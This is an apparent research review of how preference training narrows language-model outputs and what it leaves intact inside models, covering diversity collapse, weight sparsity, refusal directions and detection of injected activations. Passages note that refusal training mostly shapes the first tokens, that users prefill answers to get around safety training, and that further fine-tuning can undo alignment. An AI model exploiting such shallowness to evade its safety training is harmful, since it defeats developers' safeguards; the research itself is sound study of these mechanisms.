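More preference data doesn't help, because the calculation already uses the raters' true preferences. A million extra comparisons would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the optimum would still be 98%. In over-optimisation, by contrast, the reward model is wrong, and more comparisons make it more accurate.

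Amplifying the majority preference can be useful when disagreement comes from random error, because it works like a majority vote. Raters disagree about 37% of the time in the HH-RLHF preference data, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. Amplification does harm when the minority answer is also legitimate or is the right one. They imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another, but only the second technique works. A model that kept the 60/40 split would almost certainly try the second technique at least once in 16 attempts. A model that amplified the split to 98.3% to 1.7% would do so only about 24% of the time.

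### What the collapse theorem assumes

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, apply the same reasoning to any two answers a and b:

log(π⋆(a)/π⋆(b)) = log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

With β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴³. If the two rewards are equal, the starting odds stay the same for any β. A correct solution that starts out 15 times rarer than another with the same reward therefore remains 15 times rarer.

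GX-Chen and colleagues count both cases as collapse, because they call an optimum diverse only if every high-reward answer is likely. But in the equal-reward case, the starting model was already just as lopsided. Moving to this optimum removes wrong answers without changing the mix of right ones.

The result describes the global optimum. It assumes that training reaches that optimum, that the network can represent the optimal distribution, and that both answers start with some probability. Under these assumptions, the direction of the KL divergence matters less than is often thought. Minimising the divergence from model to target tends to pick out a single peak only when the model is too limited to match the whole target. A flexible model can match the target in either direction, so narrow outputs reflect a narrow target. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that reversing the direction of the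 penalty changes the target but can leave it equally narrow. Li et al. (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *The Choice of Divergence* that a well-chosen divergence can preserve variety when models train on tasks whose answers can be checked.

Equal rewards can still narrow the mix during training if there is no KL penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified learner with a separate adjustable score for each answer. As it trains, the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate

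pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and the remaining 60% goes to wrong answers. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.4 and both correct answers have a = 0.6. The log-odds between them then grow at a rate of 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12. The common answer pulls further ahead although it is no better. Real language models use the same weights for all answers, so they needn't follow this equation exactly, and a KL penalty would add a pull back towards the starting odds.

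### Raters who like familiar text

Small majorities matter so much under these formulas that any consistent bias among raters can decide which answer wins. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters favour typical text, since psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as an answer's true quality plus α · log π₀(y), where a positive α means that raters prefer text the base model finds probable. The optimum is then proportional to

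π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality/β)

Among equally good answers, an exponent above 1 makes the likely ones even likelier.

To measure α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The estimate was 0.57 with probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. An answer was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the two when its typicality relative to the other answer was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

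These estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be substituted directly into the exponent. If one answer's average log-probability per token is 0.3 nats higher than another's, its reward is higher by 0.57 × 0.3 = 0.17. With β = 0.1, that still multiplies its odds by about 5.5. Some of this effect may not be bias, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more typical.

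### Which stage loses the variety

If preference training were the only cause of the narrowing, a model's answers would stay varied until DPO or RLHF began. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested this on 13 checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 7B in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured the answers' variety in four ways. The main measure turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distance between pairs of vectors.

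Olmo 3 was trained along three routes. "Think" was trained on about 2.3 million demonstrations of written reasoning, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. "Instruct" started from Think's demonstration-trained model and received the same three kinds of training on different data. "RL-Zero" went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

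| Route | Demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think's answers lost most of their variety during cross-entropy training. This is compatible with the theory, because cross-entropy trains a model to match the spread of its training text, and all of Think's demonstrations came from only two other models. Instruct's demonstrations came from a wider range of sources, and training on them restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. DPO then removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Instruct had more left.

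RL-Zero's result shows that the optimum of a training objective can be a poor predictor of what a training run of limited length produces. RL-Zero models were trained without a KL penalty, yet their answers kept nearly all their variety. They also learned less than Think, solving 50 to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On mathematics the figure was 57 to 64%, and on one coding test it was under 10%. Narrowing also makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by about 24 points, but the Think model's by only 0.4.

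On story prompts, Think's wording became more varied, but the variety of its content fell by more than 60%. An AI judge still preferred stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's over 97% of the time.

### Demonstrations can widen the spread too

Skobelev and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on demonstrations necessarily narrows a model's answers. For four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families, they divided how often two of a model's answers matched by how often two people's answers matched. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means they match twice as often.

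On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, where variety was measured by how similar two solutions were in structure, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides.

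A model fine-tuned on little data can give answers that are either more varied or less varied than its training text, depending on the model and the dataset. As the amount of data grows, the variety of its answers approaches that of the text. So a model trained on demonstrations from one or two models whose answers have already narrowed will probably give a narrow range of answers too.

### Gone from the weights, or only from the default?

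A model that always tells the same joke may still be able to tell others. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the weights, because preventing Think from writing out its reasoning lowered its accuracy without restoring the variety of its answers. That result rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but it doesn't show that the network can no longer produce other answers.

Different prompts can bring back many of the answers lost to this narrowing. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for five responses along with their probabilities. This helps because the most likely joke is always the same, while the most likely list of five jokes contains five different ones. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 family, a diversity score for ordinary requests fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. With the five-response prompt, the score after DPO was about 15%, or two-thirds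 of the base model's level.

Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list. The table shows the paper's average diversity scores across the tested models.

| Task | One answer at a time | List of five | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for a list of all the answers, or worse. In a list, the model can avoid repeating itself because its earlier answers are in the context. A list therefore shows that the model can still produce the other answers, but not that it has kept their original probabilities.

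Heavy one-sided training can make it harder to get other answers from a model. In *What is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer distinguish a model's default answer from its ability to take another view on request. They used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side, then tested them on new questions.

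Models trained on demonstrations soon chose the trained side on nearly every question. As training continued, they kept choosing it even when explicitly told to choose the other side. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the second effect worse. In most cases where the models failed to switch sides, they also couldn't identify which action matched the requested view. Some could still argue for that view in their own words, although this ability later declined too.

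The researchers then took the Llama models that had almost completely stopped following such requests and briefly fine-tuned them to identify which action matched which view. On new questions, both recognition and the ability to follow requests rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default answer mostly stayed the same. This fast recovery suggests that the earlier training had blocked access to the other view without erasing it. But the recognition questions were worded much like the requests, so the models may partly have learned the task anew from the fine-tuning.

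Together with the results from prompting, this suggests that ordinary preference training mainly changes which answer a model gives by default. Dierking and colleagues deliberately used a far more one-sided signal than developers normally would, so their experiment shows what strong pressure can do, but doesn't measure the loss in deployed models.

### Objectives that keep several answers

Prompting doesn't change the model's narrow default, but a different training objective can. The KL penalty has two effects, keeping the model's answers probable under the starting model and rewarding the model for spreading its probability across answers. Slocum and colleagues give the second effect its own weight, γ. In the two-answer example, the odds then become (p/(1 − p))^(1/γ). With γ = 0.2, a 60% majority among raters leads the model to give the majority answer 88% of the time instead of 98%, and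 with γ = 1 the model matches the raters. In practice, a moderate γ worked best, because answers got worse when it was too high.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward. They choose a threshold for a good answer, find the good answer z that is most probable under the starting model, and give every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · log(π₀(z)/π₀(y))

Rarer good answers get a bonus that exactly offsets their low starting probability, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. The reported results show more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and models that design molecules.

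Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears among the current samples. In a test with four equally good solutions, ordinary training settled on one, while the adjusted version found all four. The method requires deciding when two answers count as the same, which is easy for positions on a grid but much harder for stories.

For questions on which people reasonably disagree, Dierking and colleagues let the developer decide how often each view should appear. They prove that the best model under this constraint changes only how often it expresses each view and, within each view, keeps the answers RLHF would favour. In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on a practical version of this objective moved the mix of views closer to the target and still raised the reward on a separate value.

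## What preference training leaves unchanged inside the model

Brief fine-tuning restored a lost point of view in Dierking and colleagues' models, which suggests that training can change a model's answers while leaving much of the underlying network intact. There is reason to expect this, because the KL penalty discourages large changes in the model's outputs and preference training is short and takes small steps. Nothing in the objective favours removing a skill or persona that the training prompts never elicit.

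None of this guarantees that a skill survives. InstructGPT, for example, got worse at translating from French.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In RLHF, the model learns from its own sampled answers, which tends to keep it close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains why this happens when the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Suppose the starting model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10%, and wrong answers 50%. Many possible models would always answer correctly, but some are much further from the starting model than others.

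| Always-correct model | KL divergence from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.69 |
| Always A | 0.92 |
| Always B | 2.30 |

Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives the 80/20 model, which is the closest to the original of all the models that give only correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to this model under certain conditions. Training on demonstrations that always gave answer B would instead move the model towards the furthest one. However, the theorem describes an idealised form of training. In the simplified learner that Sinha and colleagues studied, the more common correct answer kept gaining probability relative to the rarer one.

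The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left its scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning on demonstrations lowered them for the same gain on the new task. In a small test with images of digits, the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a network forgot (R² = 0.96) far better than any measure of how much its weights had changed (at most 0.58). Demonstrations chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from training on answers close to the starting model's own, which other methods can also do.

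Direct preference methods don't automatically have this advantage. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SimPO, a relative of DPO, to train a model on answers it hadn't generated, the model forgot roughly as much as it did when trained on ordinary demonstrations.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten public models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO (the usual RLHF algorithm) and DPO. This training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning on demonstrations left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

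In one comparison, the KL penalty made little difference to how many weights preference training left unchanged: 69.8% stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Training on familiar data mattered much more. DPO left 81.4% of weights unchanged in a model that had first trained on similar demonstrations, but under 8% in models that had not.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as the originals. Runs that differed only in their random seed also changed many of the same weights, with about 60% overlap, compared with 37% expected by chance. They concluded that reinforcement learning updates a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

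### Changes too small to see

Later work shows that much of this apparent lack of change comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that a weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its value before the stored number changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical step in the paper's experiments moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it takes around 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored number.

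Shenfeld and colleagues found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same rounded value. When they ran the same training entirely in 32-bit precision, no weights stayed unchanged, and performance was identical. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined the 32-bit copy of the weights that the optimiser updates and found that only 0.54% stayed the same after an update.

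Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also object to how Mukherjee and colleagues counted unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored any change of up to 0.00001, but that is 2% of a weight of 0.0005. Using a tolerance that scales with the weight, Zhu and colleagues found that 36 to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. At a higher learning rate, most of these weights changed.

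The 32-bit copy accumulates small changes until they become visible, so rounding only partly explains why weights look unchanged. A weight that still looks unchanged after hundreds of steps must have received very small updates or ones that cancelled out. Zhu and colleagues also compared five models trained from the same starting point on different data. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 0.55 to 0.60, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance, so the starting model influences where visible changes occur. The evidence supports the claim that many weights change by less than 1% of their value, but not that they stay exactly the same.

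### What the shape of an update can show

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in it, and an update can have full rank even if it changes very few weights. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix affects 0.02% of the weights but can use all 4,096 directions.

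We can infer little about what the model learned from an update's high rank, because random noise also has high rank. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, used stable rank, which divides the total squared strength of all directions by the squared strength of the strongest one. For a DPO update to a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, stable rank was 5% of its maximum, compared with 44% for noise. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

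Altaf then repeated the DPO training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the model trained on the original data favoured the better answer 65% of the time, while this control did so 51% of the time. But their updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank. Their strongest directions overlapped by 0.27, about as much as those of two runs on the original data with different seeds (0.28). In this small model with fairly weak preference learning, the update mostly reflected the texts and the training procedure, and hardly reflected the preferences.

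Preference training can also change a model's weights much less than fine-tuning on demonstrations does. In the open model OLMo 2 1B, fine-tuning on demonstrations changed the weights by 9.8% of their overall size, while DPO and reinforcement learning each changed them by under 0.5%.

A small change to the weights can still have a large effect. Altaf added random noise to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B's base model, matching the size of its real post-training update. The base model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6% with the noise, while the model with the real update scored 64.5%. Researchers therefore have to look at what the network computes, not just how much its weights changed, to find out which mechanisms survive.

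### Facts, truth and refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Llama and Mistral families with fine-tuned versions in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its activations at one position and layer with those from a true statement about Paris. If the model then classified the false statement as true, that location carried the relevant knowledge.

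The maps of these locations were almost identical in the base and fine-tuned Llama models, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Activations from the base model also nearly always worked in the fine-tuned one, but the reverse often failed. This suggests that fine-tuning keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

Models also have a *truthfulness direction*, the difference between their average activations on true and false statements. A classifier built from the base Llama model's direction was tested on activations from Meta's fully trained Instruct version. Its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a classifier built from the Instruct model, and sometimes higher. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's activations also changed its true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding the Instruct model's own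 direction.

Researchers can use the same method to find a *refusal direction* by comparing harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction to a model's activations should make it refuse harmless requests too. The table shows how often this happened in two models fine-tuned from the same Llama base.

| Direction added | Tuned on demonstrations only | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
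| From the base model | 85% | 8% |
| From the demonstration-tuned model | 100% | 98% |
| From Instruct | not tested | 100% |

The base model's direction was very different from the other two and had little effect on the Instruct model. The model tuned only on demonstrations already had the new direction, so this difference doesn't show that preference training created it. The Instruct model wasn't trained from that model, so the table doesn't compare successive stages. The base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, so refusal wasn't entirely new in the tuned models.

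Du and colleagues also studied calibration, looking at neurons in the last layer that make a model more or less confident without changing which token it ranks first. Base and fine-tuned models had largely the same neurons of this kind, so they can't explain why post-training makes models overconfident.

Feature dictionaries, usually sparse autoencoders, provide further evidence of continuity. Like transcoders, they describe a network's activity in terms of a few active features. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which dictionaries trained on a base model could reconstruct the activations of its chat version. According to the study's title, such dictionaries "usually" transfer. Successful reconstruction shows that the base model's features still describe the chat model's activations, but later layers could use those features differently.

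Most of these comparisons combine the effects of demonstrations and preference training. Lee and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of DPO, a form of preference training. After DPO had made a model less toxic, the vectors that promote toxic words remained, but small changes spread across the network bypassed them. Preference training can also create new mechanisms, such as a circuit that detects a concept planted in the model's own activations.

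### Why refusal training acts on the first words

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains this by how gradients depend on the base model's confidence.

Fine-tuning on refusals mostly teaches the model to start refusing, because the base model can already continue an answer that begins "Sorry, I can't". Suppose the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 2% as the first word of its answer to a harmful request. Fine-tuning on a refusal that starts with "Sorry" produces a gradient of −0.98 on that token's output score. If the base model gives each token after "Sorry, I can't" a probability of 99%, the gradient on each of those tokens' scores is only −0.01.

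Their first proposition makes this precise. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, then

size of the gradient of the next-token probabilities < C · √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the output scores. A second proposition applies this to fine-tuning on demonstrations and to DPO, and shows that the early tokens dominate the gradient in both. The effect also persists over many steps. A small update leaves the later predictions almost as confident as before, so their next gradient is small too. The theorem needs the learning rate to be low enough for the number of steps.

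The measured probabilities don't fully meet the theorem's assumption. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token in a refusal rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off without getting close to 100%. Lyu and colleagues argue that around 50% is high for open-ended text, but at 50% the gradient on the token's score is still −0.5, and the bound becomes C, which allows no conclusion about later tokens. The proof therefore establishes a real tendency but doesn't show that it is strong enough to explain what Qi and colleagues found. It also doesn't cover RLHF, although the softmax reduces the gradient on confident predictions there too.

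### Returning towards pretrained behaviour

If fine-tuning leaves much of the base model in place, a little further training might restore the base model's behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency *elasticity* in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. In one experiment, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. After each stage, the models continued the openings of other reviews, and a classifier measured how many continuations were positive.

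Models trained on more positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster once training on negative reviews began, then levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast drop as a rebound towards pretrained behaviour and the levelling off as a sign that the model had almost returned to it. The early drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

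The design can't fully separate a rebound from ordinary learning, because negative reviews directly teach a model to write negative text, and a model that starts with a higher score can drop further. Training on unrelated text would be a cleaner test, because it wouldn't push the model towards either kind of review.

A second experiment saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning on demonstrations. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. Ji and colleagues conclude that moving back towards the base model is easier than moving away from it. But the two directions use different texts, and more predictable text gives a lower loss. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, that alone could explain the difference.

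Their theory links the effect to the relative sizes of the datasets. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, adding a small dataset should worsen the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and a model that fits all the datasets together, whereas real training uses them in sequence. The experiments also involved no RLHF and no model above 13 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how firmly preference training holds in the largest current models.

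### New abilities or more frequent ones

If so much of the base model survives, it might already have had the abilities that appear after reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given enough attempts.

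A two-problem example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves each problem 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model averages 50% because it almost certainly solves the first but never the second.

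*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion after much longer training on more varied tasks. Its trained model solved some problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Pass@k can also overstate what a base model can do, because a model given hundreds of attempts may guess a short numerical answer without valid reasoning.

Altaf's experiments offer a little evidence that post-training can hide some abilities. Shrinking Qwen3-0.6B's whole post-training update lowered its single-attempt accuracy on hard science questions from 25.9% to 22.9%, but raised its chance of getting a question right within four attempts from 46.6% to 54.0%. Altaf warns that a gain like this could be due to chance because the study made many comparisons. On grade-school mathematics, a similar reduction raised both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of getting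 a question right within eight attempts.

Both sides could be right about different training runs. A short run mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, as in the parity experiment. A longer run makes rare solutions common, and the model can then sample variations on them that the base model would almost never have produced. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how rarely the base model must produce such solutions before we say it lacks the ability.

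These findings don't carry over directly to RLHF, because a checker can reward a correct solution that no rater would recognise. With a sound checker, training can also continue for thousands of steps, often without a KL penalty. In RLHF, developers have to stop earlier or keep the model closer to its starting point to avoid over-optimisation. RLHF therefore has less opportunity to build new abilities. Training on demonstrations, or DPO on another model's answers, can introduce solutions that the model would never have sampled itself.

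## Detecting a concept planted in the model's own activations

Preference training seems to produce at least one new ability that it wasn't designed to produce. After DPO, some models can report that researchers have altered their activations, although their training included no such alterations.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a concept planted in their own activations. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar prompts about other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then added the bread vector to the residual stream and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

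Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, reporting an injection and naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. An answer counted only if the model claimed to detect something before it mentioned the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models reported none.

Detecting the injection is more surprising than naming the concept. Adding a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model can name the concept just by writing the word the vector promotes. But the vector has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection. To answer "yes" only when there is an injection, the network has to compute something about whether its activations fit the context.

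Injection could still make "yes" more likely in general, or favour any answer that lets the model mention bread. Lindsey tested both possibilities and found that injections did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Opus 4.1 also still detected 18% of injections when the prompt let it talk about a concept of its choice after answering "no".

### What the models detect

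Some other models do have a bias towards "yes". In the small open models that *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested, injection made "yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount for the question about injection and for a control question.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two much larger open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported up to 54% of injections but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The model can apparently detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. A bias toward saying yes explains part of the result, since under one of the better injection settings Qwen also claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so bias doesn't explain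 everything.

The models may be responding to anything odd, including an odd prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were not altered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulation through the text" as a third answer, the models still couldn't tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues also point out that a system could detect injections without representing anything about its own states, by following a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grows too long.

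In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or at none, and asked the model which one instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right token in 44 to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this accuracy, and neither did writing the concept words into the text. However, the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. In one format, Llama also correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

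Zou and colleagues accept that this may be anomaly detection, but argue that it still counts as introspection if the report depends on an internal change that the text doesn't reveal. Singh and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for something stronger. Under either definition, the network has a mechanism that makes its answer depend on an unusual internal state, and no training objective specifies such a mechanism.

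### The stage of training that produces it

Lindsey found that base models often reported injections that hadn't happened, and that none did better than chance. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues found the same in the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which reported an injection in 42% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one. They then tested the open model OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of its training. The version fine-tuned on demonstrations also made many false reports and couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. After DPO, the false reports almost disappeared, and the model still detected some injections.

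To find out which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers trained the demonstration-tuned model in several ways on the same 5,000 preference pairs. The score in the table is the percentage of injections detected minus the percentage of false alarms, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

| Training | Detections minus false alarms (points) |
|---|---|
| None (demonstration-tuned model) | −11.5 |
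| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the starting model in the formula | +12.8 |
| A different loss on the same pairs, with a KL penalty | +14.3 |
| DPO with pairs swapped at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |

The grading may partly explain scores below zero. Injections garble some answers, and an AI judge counted garbled answers as failures to detect. A model that says "yes" too readily can therefore appear to detect fewer injections than it falsely reports.

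Training on the preferred answers alone did not produce the ability, and adding a KL penalty did not help. The model had to learn from the contrast between two answers. Training on reversed pairs, which contain just as much contrast, made the score worse, so it also matters which answer training favours.

The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Removing any one of eight kinds of data, such as code or science, left a score between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on a single kind gave scores from +3.8 (safety) to +14.9 (multilingual), and mathematics alone gave +7.8. The ability therefore doesn't depend on a particular set of examples about the inner workings of AI.

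These experiments used DPO and a similar loss, so they don't establish that RLHF with a separate reward model has the same effect. The low rate of false alarms also depends on the prompt's wording. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 and found that calling one "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report an injected thought about apples.

### A default "no" and what switches it off

The researchers traced the mechanism in the fully trained Gemma model, using transcoders to break its feed-forward layers into features. They found two groups of features that work in sequence.

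*Gate* features in later layers promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. *Evidence carriers*, mostly in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Once the gates are suppressed enough, the model can answer "yes".

The model has hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each sensitive to particular kinds of change. For example, one that responds to geological terms helps detect "granite", while others respond to interjections. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers converge on many of the same gates. This helps explain how the model can detect a change without identifying it.

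Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying gate values from injected runs into normal ones produced false reports of an injection up to 25% of the time. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Features that directly promote "yes" had almost no effect, so detection seems to work mainly by suppressing a "no" answer.

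Zou and colleagues also found that one mechanism affects whether a model reports a change and another affects where the model locates it, but they found these mechanisms in attention heads. A group of 32 heads affected whether the models reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma, but the tasks differ, so both results could be right.

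In Gemma's base model, the main gate responds to injections much more weakly, which suggests that later training develops the circuit. But the evidence that DPO produces the ability comes mostly from OLMo, while the circuit was found in Gemma. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to Gemma's base model, the best score was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model. Some other part of Google's training may produce most of Gemma's ability.

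### Why comparing answers might build a detector

Macar and colleagues did not identify how training produces the circuit. Any explanation has to account for why the pairs can be about almost anything, why training on the preferred answers alone is not enough, and why training on reversed pairs fails.

In a DPO update, the effects of features shared by the preferred and rejected answers largely cancel, so training concentrates on the differences between them. If rejected answers on every subject more often make claims that the context doesn't support, DPO would favour a general habit of saying "yes" only when there is evidence for it. A question about injected thoughts could trigger the same habit, with unusual activations serving as the evidence. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers would teach the opposite habit. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested whether the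 answers differ in this way.

The network may also have signals for unusual activity before DPO. Lindsey notes that tracking how likely each token is, given the earlier text, helps a model predict what comes next. Preference training might only connect such signals to the model's answer. The weak gate response in Gemma's base model is compatible with this, because the base model could be missing the default "no" rather than the signals.

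Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that a model could compare its outputs with earlier activations to notice when a user has written part of its answer, which users often do to get around safety training. When Lindsey forced a Claude model to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", it usually said afterwards that this was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the bread vector before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended. The injection had this effect most strongly at an earlier layer than the one where the model best detected injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

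On current evidence, the detector is a by-product of preference training, since the data never reward a correct report of an injection.

### What each objective rewards in a self-description

Researchers can check a model's report of an injected concept because they know whether they injected one. They have no such way to check a model's claim that it has feelings, or that it has none.

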